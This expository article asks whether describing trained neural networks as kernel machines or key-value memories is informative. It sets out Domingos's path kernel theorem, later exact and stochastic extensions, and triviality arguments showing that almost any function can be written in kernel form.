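# Triviality objections to describing neural networks as kernel machines or memories

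## Kernels, stored examples and lookup tables

A neural network is a function whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function fits a set of examples. Several mathematical results show that the trained function can also be written as a weighted comparison between a new input and the training examples. This *redescription* is a second way of writing the function that leaves all its outputs unchanged. Some researchers conclude that networks memorise their data and compare new cases with what they have memorised. Critics answer that almost any function can be written this way, so we learn nothing about networks in particular from the fact that they can be.

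The computer scientist Pedro Domingos opened the current dispute with *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend Domingos's result to the randomised training methods that engineers use, and also describe the outcome as a kind of memory that is filled during training and consulted to make predictions.

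Reducing neural networks to kernel methods is appealing because it could make them easier to understand. The machine-learning theorist Mikhail Belkin told Quanta Magazine (2021) that a network is a bit like a Rube Goldberg machine, so convoluted that nobody knows which part of it matters. Kernel methods lack that complexity, and Belkin hopes that reducing networks to them will isolate the part that matters. If the critics are right, the reduction would work equally well for a function that has no such part.

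### Kernels and feature space

A *kernel* is a function K(x, x') that takes two inputs and returns a number scoring their similarity. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives the standard definition, which requires that there be a function φ that maps inputs to vectors such that K(x, x') is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x'). The inner product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The space containing these vectors is called the *feature space*.

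For real numbers x and x', the kernel K(x, x') = (1 + xx')² expands to 1 + 2xx' + x²x'², which is the inner product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x', x'²). The feature space therefore has three dimensions, but we can calculate K without computing these vectors. Some other kernels have infinite-dimensional feature spaces and are no harder to calculate.

Kernels can also be identified without reference to φ. A symmetric function K is *positive definite* if the sum Σ c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is never negative, for any finite list of inputs x_1, …, x_n and any real numbers c_1, …, c_n. The kernels are exactly the positive definite functions. Every kernel is positive definite because, when K is an inner product, the sum is the squared length of the vector Σ c_i φ(x_i), which cannot be negative. To show that every positive definite function is a kernel, Hofmann and colleagues construct a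 feature space from K itself, letting φ(x) be the function that gives each input's similarity to x.

Some sensible measures of similarity fail the test. *A Theory of Learning with Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Srebro, 2008) gives two documents a similarity of 1 if they share an author or a keyword, and 0 otherwise. Suppose A and B share an author, B and C share a keyword, and A and C share nothing. With c = (1, −1, 1) the sum is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so this measure is not a kernel. If it were, each document would correspond to a vector of length 1, and two such vectors with inner product 1 must be the same vector. A, B and C would then all have the same vector, which is impossible because A and C have similarity 0.

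Conversely, a legitimate kernel K can score similarity in ways no person would, because "similar" here means only that K returns a high number. In a discussion on the mathematics board nForum, the philosopher David Corfield (2021) considers handwritten digits stored as 30 × 30 grids of grey values and compared by the distance between the resulting lists of 900 numbers. Shifting a "1" a couple of pixels to the right gives it a low similarity to the original under such a kernel. Scrambling the pixels of every image by the same permutation leaves all the similarities unchanged.

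### Kernel machines

A *kernel machine* predicts by comparing a new input, the query, with *stored examples* x_1, …, x_n:

f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b

Each stored example contributes its similarity to the query x, multiplied by a weight a_i that may be positive or negative. The definition in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) requires that the weights not depend on x and that the offset b be constant. The usual procedure guarantees this. As *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) describes it, someone chooses the kernel by hand, and an optimisation algorithm then sets the weights. When a query arrives, only the similarities remain to be computed.

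The weights in a kernel machine must not depend on the query, because otherwise a single stored example x_1 would be enough to reproduce any function g wherever K(x, x_1) is not zero. Setting the weight to g(x)/K(x, x_1) makes the product g(x). The formula would still look like a comparison, but the output would be determined entirely by the choice of weight. Bell and colleagues object that in Domingos's version both the weights and the constant depend on the query.

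A small machine that follows the rule stores the point 0 with weight +1 and the point 1 with weight −1, with b set to zero. It uses a *Gaussian kernel*, K(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²), which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For the query 0.25, the similarity to 0 is exp(−0.0625), about 0.939, and the similarity to 1 is exp(−0.5625), about 0.570. The output is the difference, about 0.37. The output is zero at 0.5, where the two similarities cancel, and about −0.37 at 0.75. At 3, far from both stored points, it is only about −0.02.

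Corfield describes kernels of this type in terms of heat. Each stored point with a positive weight is a hot spot, and each one with a negative weight is a cold spot. The heat spreads for a fixed time, and then one reads the temperature at the query.

The *kernel norm* measures the size of such a function by the kernel's own standard. Leaving b aside,

‖f‖² = Σ a_i a_j K(x_i, x_j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of stored examples, each example's pairing with itself included. For the machine above this is 1 + 1 − 2 exp(−1), or about 1.26. Its outputs at its two stored points are 0.63 and −0.63. Now ask for those same two outputs at 0 and 0.1 instead of at 0 and 1. The kernel scores 0 and 0.1 as 0.99 similar, so the two contributions nearly cancel, and the weights have to grow from 1 to about 64 in size to make up for it. The squared norm rises to about 80. In general, a function that gives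 very different outputs to inputs the kernel counts as alike has a large norm. In Corfield's picture it needs extremely hot and extremely cold spots, which is a warning of overfitting: a match to the training examples that will not carry over to new ones.

Learning algorithms therefore often penalise the norm. Unser (2019), in *A Representer Theorem for Deep Neural Networks*, reviews two classical results about such methods that are relevant to the dispute. The first is the representer theorem, which states that the best penalised fit for a fixed kernel is always a weighted sum over the training examples. The second is that many kernels are universal, meaning that their weighted sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough stored points.

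### Lookup tables

The simplest memory is a *lookup table*, a list of inputs with an output for each. The chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which the key 2 has the value 10 and the key 5 has the value 20. The query 5 returns 20, while the query 4 returns nothing because no key matches it.

A soft lookup can answer a query that matches no stored key, because it scores every key. If the score is minus the squared distance, then for the query 4, the key 2 scores −4 and the key 5 scores −1. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total gives the two keys weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The answer is the weighted average of the values, about 19.5. A mechanism that matches an input against stored keys and returns a mixture of the attached values is a *key-value memory*. Attention, the component that lets a language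 model draw on earlier parts of a text, is a key-value memory by design, but its keys come from the text the model is processing rather than from a list of training examples.

The exponentiated scores are the Gaussian kernel of the previous example, so soft lookup and kernel machines are closely related. An ordinary kernel machine keeps the multiplier on each similarity fixed, but in soft lookup that multiplier changes with the query, because soft lookup divides by the total similarity.

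How much a soft lookup resembles a table depends on the width of the kernel. With a very narrow kernel, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest key, and the system returns that key's value. With a very wide kernel, every key gets equal weight, so the output is the average of all the values whatever the query. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with 40 noisy observations of a curve. A width of 0.1 reproduced the noise in individual points, a width of 2 flattened the fitted curve towards a horizontal line, and a width of 0.5 followed the true curve well except near the ends. The description "it compares the input with stored examples" therefore covers everything from near-copying to almost ignoring the input.

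### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units and, at least on its face, contains no list of examples. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some numbers, adds the results, subtracts an offset and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, often one that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The multipliers and offsets are the network's *parameters*, and a modern network has millions or billions of them.

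*Gradient descent* is the usual way to set them. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, recording how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Each step of training moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate. Courtois and colleagues say the learning rate is typically between 0.00001 and 0.1. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, because going through the whole dataset every time would take too much computation.

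The smallest possible case is a "network" f(x) = wx with one parameter. It has one training example, the input 2 with desired output 6, so the loss is (2w − 6)². Training starts at w = 0, where the slope of the loss is −24. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step takes w to 1.2, the second takes it to 1.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. One can then discard the training example, since the system needs only the number 3 and answers every query by multiplying the input by it.

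The same training run can also be described as building a kernel machine with one stored example. Each step added a multiple of the training input, 2, to w. The first step added 0.6 × 2, the second added 0.36 × 2, and the coefficients over all the steps sum to 1.5. The trained function 3x is therefore 1.5 × K(x, 2), where K(x, x') = xx' is the kernel and 1.5 is the stored example's weight. Domingos's theorem adds up the updates in a similar way for models whose gradients change during training, using what Domingos calls the path kernel.

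### What a system computes, and how

The two readings compute the same function by different procedures. The first multiplies the query by 3. The second fetches the stored 2, scores the query against it and multiplies the score by 1.5. Overwriting the stored 2 with a 4 would change the second procedure's answers, but the first has no stored example to overwrite.

A system's outputs on all possible inputs determine *which function* it computes, but not *how* it computes that function. Bell and colleagues say explicitly that their equivalence between networks and kernel machines concerns which function is computed, since the two "form identical maps from input to output". The claim that networks memorise and compare sounds like a claim about the procedure, and it takes further argument to show that from identical outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins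 Computational Explanation*, look to causal structure to explain what it takes for a system to implement a given computation. Roughly, matching outputs is not enough, because the steps of the computation must also correspond to parts of the system that have the right effects on one another.

### What "trivial" means

In this dispute, a description is *trivial* when it is true but uninformative, because it is true of everything, or nearly everything, of the kind in question. A *triviality argument* tries to show that a description is trivial. Such arguments are familiar from the philosophy of mind. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, reports the charge that the computational theory of mind explains nothing, since buckets of water and possibly even stones would also carry out the computations that are supposed to account for thought. The extreme view is that every physical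 system implements every computational model simultaneously. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, notes that some philosophers think this view makes talk of implementation vacuous and unfit for serious science, and argues that this does not follow if such talk is always relative to a context.

A description is trivial in this sense if it applies to everything of the kind being described, so a critic can call the kernel description trivial and still accept every one of the theorems. A trivial description can also be hard to prove. Every whole number is a sum of four squares, if zero counts as a square, and Lagrange proved this in 1770 after Euler had tried and failed. But being a sum of four squares doesn't distinguish 7 from any other whole number. Being a sum of two squares does distinguish some numbers from others, since 5 has that property and 7 doesn't. The proof of Domingos's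 theorem is only a few lines of calculus, but its shortness doesn't make the theorem trivial in this sense.

The example also helps the defenders, because an objection to a general statement does not automatically apply to a more specific one. Saying that 7 is a sum of four squares is uninformative, but that it equals 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 is a fact about 7. Similarly, practically any function might equal some kernel machine, but only one function equals the kernel machine with a particular kernel, stored examples and weights.

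## The case that trained networks are kernel machines or memories

The one-parameter network above was easy to rewrite as a kernel machine. Networks with many layers are harder, because the direction in which an example pushes the parameters depends on their current values. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* proves that one can still divide every change in the network's output among the training examples, and that each example's share is proportional to its similarity to the query.

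### The path kernel theorem

Domingos takes any model whose output y(x) is a differentiable function of its parameters w_1, …, w_d. The total loss L is a sum of separate losses, one for each training example x_i. The proof idealises gradient descent by letting the learning rate shrink to zero, so that the parameters slide continuously down the slope of the loss instead of moving in jumps. This idealisation is *gradient flow*:

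dw_j/dt = −∂L/∂w_j

As the parameters move, the output on a query x moves with them. By the chain rule, each parameter contributes the sensitivity of the output to that parameter, multiplied by the parameter's speed:

dy(x)/dt = Σ_j ∂y(x)/∂w_j · dw_j/dt = −Σ_j ∂y(x)/∂w_j · ∂L/∂w_j

The parameters affect the loss only through the outputs on the training examples, so a second use of the chain rule splits the slope of the loss by example:

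∂L/∂w_j = Σ_i ℓ_i′ · ∂y(x_i)/∂w_j

Here ℓ_i′ is the rate at which example i's loss rises with the network's output on that example. With squared error it is twice the gap between output and target, so it fades as the network comes to fit the example. Substituting this into the previous line, and doing the sum over parameters first, gives

dy(x)/dt = −Σ_i ℓ_i′ K_t(x, x_i), where K_t(x, x′) = Σ_j ∂y(x)/∂w_j · ∂y(x′)/∂w_j

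K_t is the *tangent kernel* at time t. It is a kernel in the strict sense because it is an inner product of two lists of sensitivities. Two inputs count as similar, even if they don't look alike, when adjusting the parameters to raise the output on one would also raise the output on the other. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs but close together in this feature space.

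Adding up the changes from the start of training to the end gives the final output:

y(x) = y_0(x) − Σ_i ∫ ℓ_i′ K_t(x, x_i) dt

where y_0 is the network before training. The one-parameter network is a quick check. Its sensitivity at x is x itself, whatever the value of w, so K_t(x, 2) is always 2x. The loss slope ℓ′ starts at −12 and decays to zero as exp(−8t), which makes the integral of −ℓ′ equal to 12/8, or 1.5. The output is 1.5 × 2x = 3x, as before.

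One step remains. To give the formula the shape of a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the *path kernel*, K(x, x_i) = ∫ K_t(x, x_i) dt, which is the tangent kernel accumulated over the whole course of training. The result is

y(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b

where b is y_0(x) and a_i is the average of −ℓ_i′ over training. The average gives more weight to the moments when the tangent kernel rated x and x_i as more similar.

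### Weights that change with the query

That last average involves x, and so does b. Domingos acknowledges in the first remark after the proof that the result therefore differs from typical kernel machines, which is what Bell and colleagues object to. The defence is that the weights still play a familiar role, because examples to which the loss was more sensitive during learning get more weight. The constant b is just the model that training started from. If the loss includes a penalty on the parameters, as it often does in practice, b gains a further term.

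A made-up case shows how the weight comes to depend on the query. Suppose training has two stages, each of length 1, and for one stored example −ℓ′ is 4 in the first stage and 1 in the second. Query A has a tangent-kernel similarity to the example of 3 in the first stage and 1 in the second. Query B has 1 and then 3. Both queries have a path kernel of 4 with the example. The example contributes 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 to the output on A and 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 to the output on B, so its weight is 3.25 for A and 1.75 for B. The weights differ because the path kernel adds up similarity over training without recording when each query resembled the example, so the weight has to account for that timing.

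Domingos's second remark suggests avoiding this by leaving the loss slope inside the integral and calling the whole integral ∫ ℓ_i′ K_t(x, x_i) dt a "loss-weighted path kernel". Every weight a_i is then −1. In the example, the new kernel takes the values −13 and −7, and multiplying by −1 recovers the two contributions. The weights no longer depend on the query, but the similarity score now includes the stored example's loss, and therefore its label. A kernel has to be symmetric, but swapping the query and the stored example would generally change this score. For the same reason, Bell and colleagues reject an earlier single-kernel construction by other researchers.

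Courtois and colleagues think it is more informative to stop before the final multiplication and division. At any instant of training, the rate of change dy(x)/dt is exactly a kernel machine with kernel K_t, weights −ℓ_i′ that are the same for every query, and a constant of zero. The trained network is the initial network plus a continuous succession of these kernel machines, each with its own kernel.

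### What Domingos infers

The theorem holds for networks with any number of layers. This is surprising because, as Domingos notes, a deep network can represent some functions exponentially more compactly than a shallow one, and so would seem to be irreducible to a kernel machine. But which function a network ends up representing depends on the learning algorithm, and in Domingos's words, "learning by gradient descent is a strong enough constraint" to guarantee the kernel form. This dependence on training is the main reason to consider the result substantive. The derivation uses the training procedure at every stage, and the resulting kernel is specific to one network and its training history.

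Under gradient flow, each example pushes the parameters along its own gradient, so the final parameters equal the initial ones plus a weighted sum of the examples' gradients, accumulated over training. Domingos concludes that the weights of a deep network are in this sense a superposition of the training examples. The network matches a query against all of them at once, without storing them separately. Domingos thinks this makes the weights much easier to interpret. People already try to explain an output by looking for training examples close to the query in some simple space, and the path kernel would identify the right space to search.

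The view that trained networks are kernel machines would also explain some observed behaviour. Deep networks often seem to memorise and replay whole training examples even when they generalise well, and their performance can collapse as a query moves away from the nearest training example. Domingos says we should expect both from kernel machines.

Domingos's most ambitious conclusion is that deep learning relies on predefined features, as older methods did. The usual view is that deep learning succeeds because networks discover new ways of representing their data instead of using features that people designed. He argues that the features are the gradients of a function that the engineer fixed by choosing the architecture, and that gradient descent only selects among them. On this account, the knowledge that engineers have built into architectures, such as the insensitivity of image networks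 to an object's position, is part of the kernel. If he is right, the discovery of representations is still an unsolved problem, and he suggests that it may need entirely new methods.

This last inference is weaker than the others. The architecture fixes the formula for the gradients, but their values depend on the current parameters, which training changes. An engineer who writes down a kernel in advance knows how similar any two inputs are before seeing any data, which is not possible with the path kernel. Whether selecting from such a large and changing set of features differs from discovering a representation depends partly on how the terms are defined, but the experiments below show that the similarities change a great deal.

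### An exact version for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, and Bell and colleagues found a way to handle them exactly. They treat each step as moving the parameters along the straight line from w_s to w_{s+1}. The training examples' gradients at w_s set the direction of the step, so the calculation holds them fixed along the line. The query's gradient varies along the line, so the calculation integrates it. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives the exact change in the output, however long the step.

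The sum over N steps is a sum of N kernel machines, one per step. The weight of example i at step s is −ηℓ_i′, which does not depend on the query. To keep each kernel symmetric, Bell and colleagues tag every point as a stored example or a query. A stored example's features are the gradient at the start of the step, and a query's features are the gradients along the whole line. They describe this as non-standard but valid. The constant b is the network's initial output, which is a true constant only if the untrained network gives the same output for every input. They ensure this by setting the final layer's weights to zero before training.

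The N machines merge into one if each example's loss slope stays the same throughout training. Classifiers can meet this condition if the final conversion into log-probabilities is counted as part of the network. The standard loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its slope is always −1 for that class and 0 for every other class. With squared error, the slope shrinks as the fit improves, and Bell and colleagues could not reduce the sum to a single kernel machine.

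When the definition is met this way, an example's weight records only its class, and the kernel contains everything else the network has learned. The kernel also isn't unique. Bell and colleagues point out that joining w_s to w_{s+1} by a different route, for example by changing one parameter at a time, gives another kernel machine with the same outputs.

They checked the construction numerically. On three clusters of synthetic points in 100 dimensions, the kernel machine reproduced the outputs of a network with one hidden layer to within the computer's rounding error. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the match for a small image network depended on how finely they approximated the integral along each step. One evaluation per step, which corresponds to the earlier versions of the path kernel, gave a visibly poor match, and 200 gave a close one.

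A person would not have chosen the kernel they recovered. Its values did not track the ordinary distance between points, and in most directions it gave more confident predictions farther from the training data. Some examples near the boundaries between classes counted for slightly more than others, probably because the network kept making errors on them late in training. Most of the contributions to a prediction reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. Bell and colleagues conclude that the network mostly uses a wide aggregation of data to fit a transformation of the input space, after which only a simple calculation remains. The network is still a kernel machine, but this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning discovers no representations.

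### Where the kernel explained small networks

Courtois and colleagues asked whether the kernel helps a person understand what a network does. They first trained a network with about 150 parameters to distinguish points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a disc of radius 0.5. It classified all 1,024 training points correctly, with a boundary at a radius of roughly 0.75. For various queries, they listed the 100 training points most similar to the query under the tangent kernel at the end of training. These were much the same as the 100 nearest points by ordinary distance. They also trained a separate linear classifier on the network's tangent features, and its boundary closely matched the network's.

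Part of that match follows from algebra. If a network's last layer is linear, the derivative of the output with respect to each of that layer's weights is the signal that weight multiplies. The tangent features therefore include every signal entering the last layer, and the network's output is a linear function of these features. So if the network separates the classes perfectly, a linear classifier on its tangent features can too.

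Courtois and colleagues set a harder test, in which a network received the outline of a shape and had to produce the filled shape. A simple rule solves the problem: scan each row from left to right, and switch between outside and inside at each crossing of the outline. A large image network trained on 10,000 shapes filled new shapes of the same kind with an overlap of 99.8 per cent between its answers and the correct ones. On a much more intricate shape the overlap fell to 51 per cent, so the network had not learned the rule. Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos's view that a network compares new cases with known ones.

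Courtois and colleagues could not compute the kernel for that network, so they studied a one-dimensional version with 64 positions and two marked points, where the network had to classify whether the centre lay between the points. After training on 1,024 examples, it classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. Under the tangent kernel, two inputs were most similar when they shared exactly one marked point. But the researchers found it very hard to work out from the kernel how the network separated the classes, and they expect the difficulty to grow with the dimension of the data.

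These results support the comparison picture less than Courtois and colleagues suggest. They trained the two-point network by plain gradient descent with a smooth activation function, the case Domingos's theorem covers, and it found a perfect solution. So a network can have the kernel form whether or not it learns the right rule. Predicting which will happen requires knowing the particular kernel, which nobody has seen in the shape-filling case.

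### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Domingos had already sketched how the proof might cover training on random batches. Guo and colleagues work this out by approximating the random training steps with a continuous process that drifts smoothly down the slope, plus noise. Their theorem gives the expected output, averaged over the random choices of batches, as the initial output plus a sum over training of loss slopes multiplied by tangent-kernel similarities. The error is of the order of the learning rate. This average over possible runs differs somewhat from the single network an engineer ends up with, but the theorem does not require the learning rate to shrink to zero.

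Guo and colleagues also cover several *optimisers*, methods that modify the plain gradient step. *Momentum* carries part of each update over into later ones, so the formula compares an example's gradient at one time with the query's gradient at later times, and the influence decays exponentially with the delay. RMSprop takes smaller steps along parameters whose gradients have recently been large, which amounts to rescaling the feature space before taking the inner product. The widely used Adam does both, and its error term is larger, of the order of the square root of the learning rate. All of these theorems assume a smooth network. With the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, the conditions hold only within regions of the parameter space, and Guo and colleagues leave the crossings between regions to future work.

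They call the memory in their reading a feature-space memory because it consists of an evolving geometry of gradients. One of their tasks again separated a circle from a disc inside it, but the disc had a radius of about 0.89, which left a much narrower gap. The 100 points nearest to the query by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes. The 100 points most similar to it under the tangent kernel became steadily more uniform in class during training, until most of them shared the query's label. Courtois and colleagues may therefore have seen agreement with ordinary distance because their gap was wide.

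The same thing happened with images. Guo and colleagues took 100 images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and computed the similarity of every pair. Similarities within and between classes were jumbled before training, but afterwards they were high within classes and near zero between them. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 formed clear clusters for those digits in its feature space, but none for 5 to 9. In a network trained on digits, the letters M, N, U, V and A had uniformly low similarity to all the digits.

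A very small network shows how errors can arise on unfamiliar inputs. It had six units, each of which switched on when the input exceeded a threshold, and it was trained to learn the line 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Five thresholds started at 1 and the sixth at 2. No training input switched on the sixth unit, so its gradient was always zero and training never adjusted it. For any input above 2, that unit switched on and added an untrained contribution to the output. In kernel terms, such an input has a component in a direction of feature space where no stored example has one, so no weighted sum over the examples can correct the output along that direction. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for squared error: once training has settled, the remaining error lies almost entirely in directions that the kernel cannot reach.

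Their plots, like those of Courtois and colleagues, show the tangent kernel at single moments. They reveal which inputs the network treats as alike at that moment, but not how much each example contributed to a given output over all of training. Calculating that contribution also requires the loss slopes, which Bell and colleagues included in their sums.

### A linear layer as a memory of its training

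A second group of redescriptions uses the vocabulary of memory instead of kernels, and applies to parts of a network instead of the whole. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, start from the linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Almost every network contains such layers. Each time gradient descent processes a training example, it adds to W the product of two vectors: the input x_t that reached the layer, and an error signal e_t, which is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. After T such updates,

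W = W_0 + Σ_t e_t x_tᵀ

where W_0 is the initial matrix and e_t x_tᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of e_t with an entry of x_t. Multiplying by a new input x gives

Wx = W_0 x + Σ_t e_t (x_t · x)

The sum on the right is a key-value memory. The keys are the past inputs, the values are the past error signals, and the inner product x_t · x determines how much of each value to return.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and initial weights of zero. The first update has input (1, 0) and error signal 0.5, and the second has input (1, 1) and error signal −0.2. The weights end up as (0.3, −0.2), so the query (2, 1) gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The layer can also be described as a memory that stores each input as a key and its error signal as a value. The query's dot products with the two keys are 2 and 3, so the memory returns 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4.

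Unlike Domingos's theorem, this identity holds exactly at any learning rate. Irie and colleagues do not claim that the mathematics is new. It goes back to work by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer in 1964 on the perceptron, an early one-layer network. But the identity describes a single layer as a memory, not the whole network. The keys are the training data themselves only in the first layer, since deeper layers use the signals they received from earlier layers at each moment of training.

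Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in this form, because the memory holds the whole training history and only retrieval can fail. They used this form to study the well-known problem of networks getting worse at an earlier task after training on a new one. A network trained on MNIST reached 97 per cent accuracy on digits. After further training on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothes, its accuracy on digits fell to 45 per cent. In one case the network classified a clear "1" as class 3, which stands for dresses in Fashion-MNIST. The keys for the digit 1 still matched the query strongly, but in the last layer the keys for dresses matched it more strongly overall. Masking every entry from the second round of training would restore the old performance, because it would undo exactly the updates made in that round.

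For a network trained on digits alone, the memory had 384,000 entries, from 3,000 updates with 128 images each. Irie and colleagues added up the matching strengths for each class of training image. When the network classified a test image correctly, the correct class had the largest total 75 per cent of the time in the first layer and 85 per cent in the last. When the network was wrong, the class with the largest total in the last layer was the network's answer 60 per cent of the time and the true label only 21 per cent of the time. The totals therefore track the network's output and not just the digit in the image.

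They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text. A test sentence about the role of a warship matched most strongly with training passages that were about other warships and had a similar grammatical form. A passage about the singer Nina Simone had much the same form but was not among the best matches.

These analyses measure how strongly each key matches but leave out the error signals, which determine what a match does to the output. When Irie and colleagues multiplied the match strengths by the size of the error signals, they found no consistent trend, presumably because the size leaves out the signs. They acknowledge that the method shows which training examples the layer combines but not how the combination becomes a meaningful answer. They also note that the memory form is not unique, since the same matrix can be broken up into a more compact set of keys and values. Their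 form has the advantage that its keys come from the training data.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The other memory reading concerns transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers with *feed-forward layers*, which process each position in the text separately and hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, leaving out its offsets, as

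FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where K and V are two matrices of learned parameters and f is the activation function. The layer takes the inner product of the input with each row of K, applies f, and uses the results as coefficients in a sum of the rows of V. If f turned the scores into weights as the soft lookup described earlier does, the layer would be exactly such a lookup, with the rows of K as keys and the rows of V as values. In the standard transformer f does not normalise the scores, and Geva and colleagues describe this as the only difference.

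They credit the observation to earlier work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues. They also propose that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that its value favours the words likely to come next. In their illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value puts most of the probability on the word "while". They support the proposal with evidence about what individual keys respond to in a model with 4,096 such pairs in each of its 16 layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading, giving the same formula and describing the layer as a possible module for retrieving knowledge.

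The formula alone would not support the claim about content, since it also holds for an untrained transformer with random parameters. The keys are also not stored examples, because they are parameters, and their number does not grow with the amount of training text. But each key is a row of a weight matrix, so the result about linear layers implies that, under plain gradient descent, it equals its initial value plus a sum of the inputs that reached the layer during training, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of the error signal. A single key in the sense of Geva and colleagues therefore combines many keys in the sense of Irie and colleagues.

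## The case that such descriptions fit any function

The key-value formula for a feed-forward layer fits a transformer with random parameters just as well as a trained one. The triviality objection extends this point to kernel machines. To write a function as a kernel machine, we need a kernel, stored examples and weights. If we can choose even one of these freely after seeing the function, practically every function will fit, so we would learn nothing about a trained network from the fact that it fits.

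### Choosing the kernel last

Take any function f and define

K(x, x') = f(x)f(x')

This is a legitimate kernel with a one-dimensional feature space, because φ(x) is the number f(x) and the inner product of two numbers is their product. Under the definition that Steinwart (2001), in *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency of Support Vector Machines*, uses, any map from inputs to vectors yields a kernel, wherever the map comes from. Now pick an input x_0 at which f is not zero, store it, and give it the weight 1/f(x_0). The machine's output is

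(1/f(x_0)) · K(x, x_0) = f(x)f(x_0)/f(x_0) = f(x)

The weight does not depend on the query and the constant b is zero, so this machine meets the strict definition of a kernel machine.

For example, let f(x) be the number of letters in the English name of the whole number x. Store 7, whose name has five letters, with the weight 1/5. For the query 12, whose name has six letters, the kernel multiplies the two letter counts to get 6 × 5 = 30, and the output is 30/5 = 6. The machine is right about every number, but it is useless because computing the similarity between 12 and 7 already requires counting the letters in "twelve".

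Requiring the machine to use all the training examples does not avoid the triviality objection. Give each example x_i the weight f(x_i)/S, where S is the sum of f(x_j)² over the training set. The weighted sum is again f(x), as long as f is nonzero on at least one training example. If f is a network that fits its training data, each example's weight is proportional to its label, and a real learning procedure might produce weights like these.

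The kernel norm does not rule out such trivial descriptions either. For the machine with one stored example, the squared norm is the squared weight times K(x_0, x_0), which is f(x_0)²/f(x_0)² = 1. The norm stays at 1 however wildly f behaves, because the kernel is built from f.

The statement "f is a kernel machine" is true of every function if the kernel is left unspecified, because this kernel is always available. (The zero function only needs a weight of zero.) Nobody proposes this kernel as an account of a real network. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly choose the mapping after the fact when they argue that every physical system implements every computation.

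### Letting the weights vary with the query

An ordinary kernel can also reproduce any function f if the weights may depend on the query. A single stored example x_0 is enough, with a weight of f(x)/K(x, x_0) at query x. The Gaussian kernel is never zero, so this weight is defined for every query. If the stored point is 0, the query 3 has a similarity of exp(−9), or about 0.00012. To produce the function f(x) = x, the weight at that query has to be about 24,300, which cancels the low similarity.

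Allowing the "constant" to depend on the query makes the description even more permissive. One can set b(x) = f(x) and give every stored example a weight of zero, which reproduces f without comparing the query to any example.

Letting the weights vary does little to make a description trivial if a rule fixed in advance determines how they vary. In a soft lookup, the weights change with the query, but the output is always a weighted average of the stored values, so it can never exceed the largest or fall below the smallest, which rules out many functions. The triviality objection applies when someone derives the weights from the function they are supposed to explain.

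### Adding stored points without limit

Suppose the kernel is ordinary and the weights are constant, but any number of points can be stored, whether or not they are training examples. If the kernel is universal, its weighted sums can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

A kernel machine with the kernel K(x, x') = exp(2xx') can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. The kernel's power series is the sum of (2xx')ⁿ/n! over all n ≥ 0, so its features are the powers 1, x, x², and so on, each multiplied by a positive constant. Weighted sums of finitely many of these features are polynomials, and Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any such function.

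One still has to get the powers out of the kernel, and stored points can do this. Store 0 with the weight −100 and 0.01 with the weight 100. Since K(x, 0) is always 1, the output is

100 × (exp(0.02x) − 1)

which is close to 2x when x is not too large. At x = 1 it is 2.02, and at x = −1 it is −1.98. A third stored point nearby gives access to x², a fourth to x³, and so on.

Steinwart proves that dividing a universal kernel K(x, x') by the square root of K(x, x)K(x', x') gives another universal kernel. For exp(2xx'), that square root is exp(x² + x'²), so dividing gives exp(−(x − x')²), the Gaussian kernel.

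The machine that produces the line 2x compares each query with 0 and 0.01, but it would be odd to say it remembers them. The two points are just convenient for building the line and need not occur in any data, and the weights of 100 and −100 are not labels or averages of labels.

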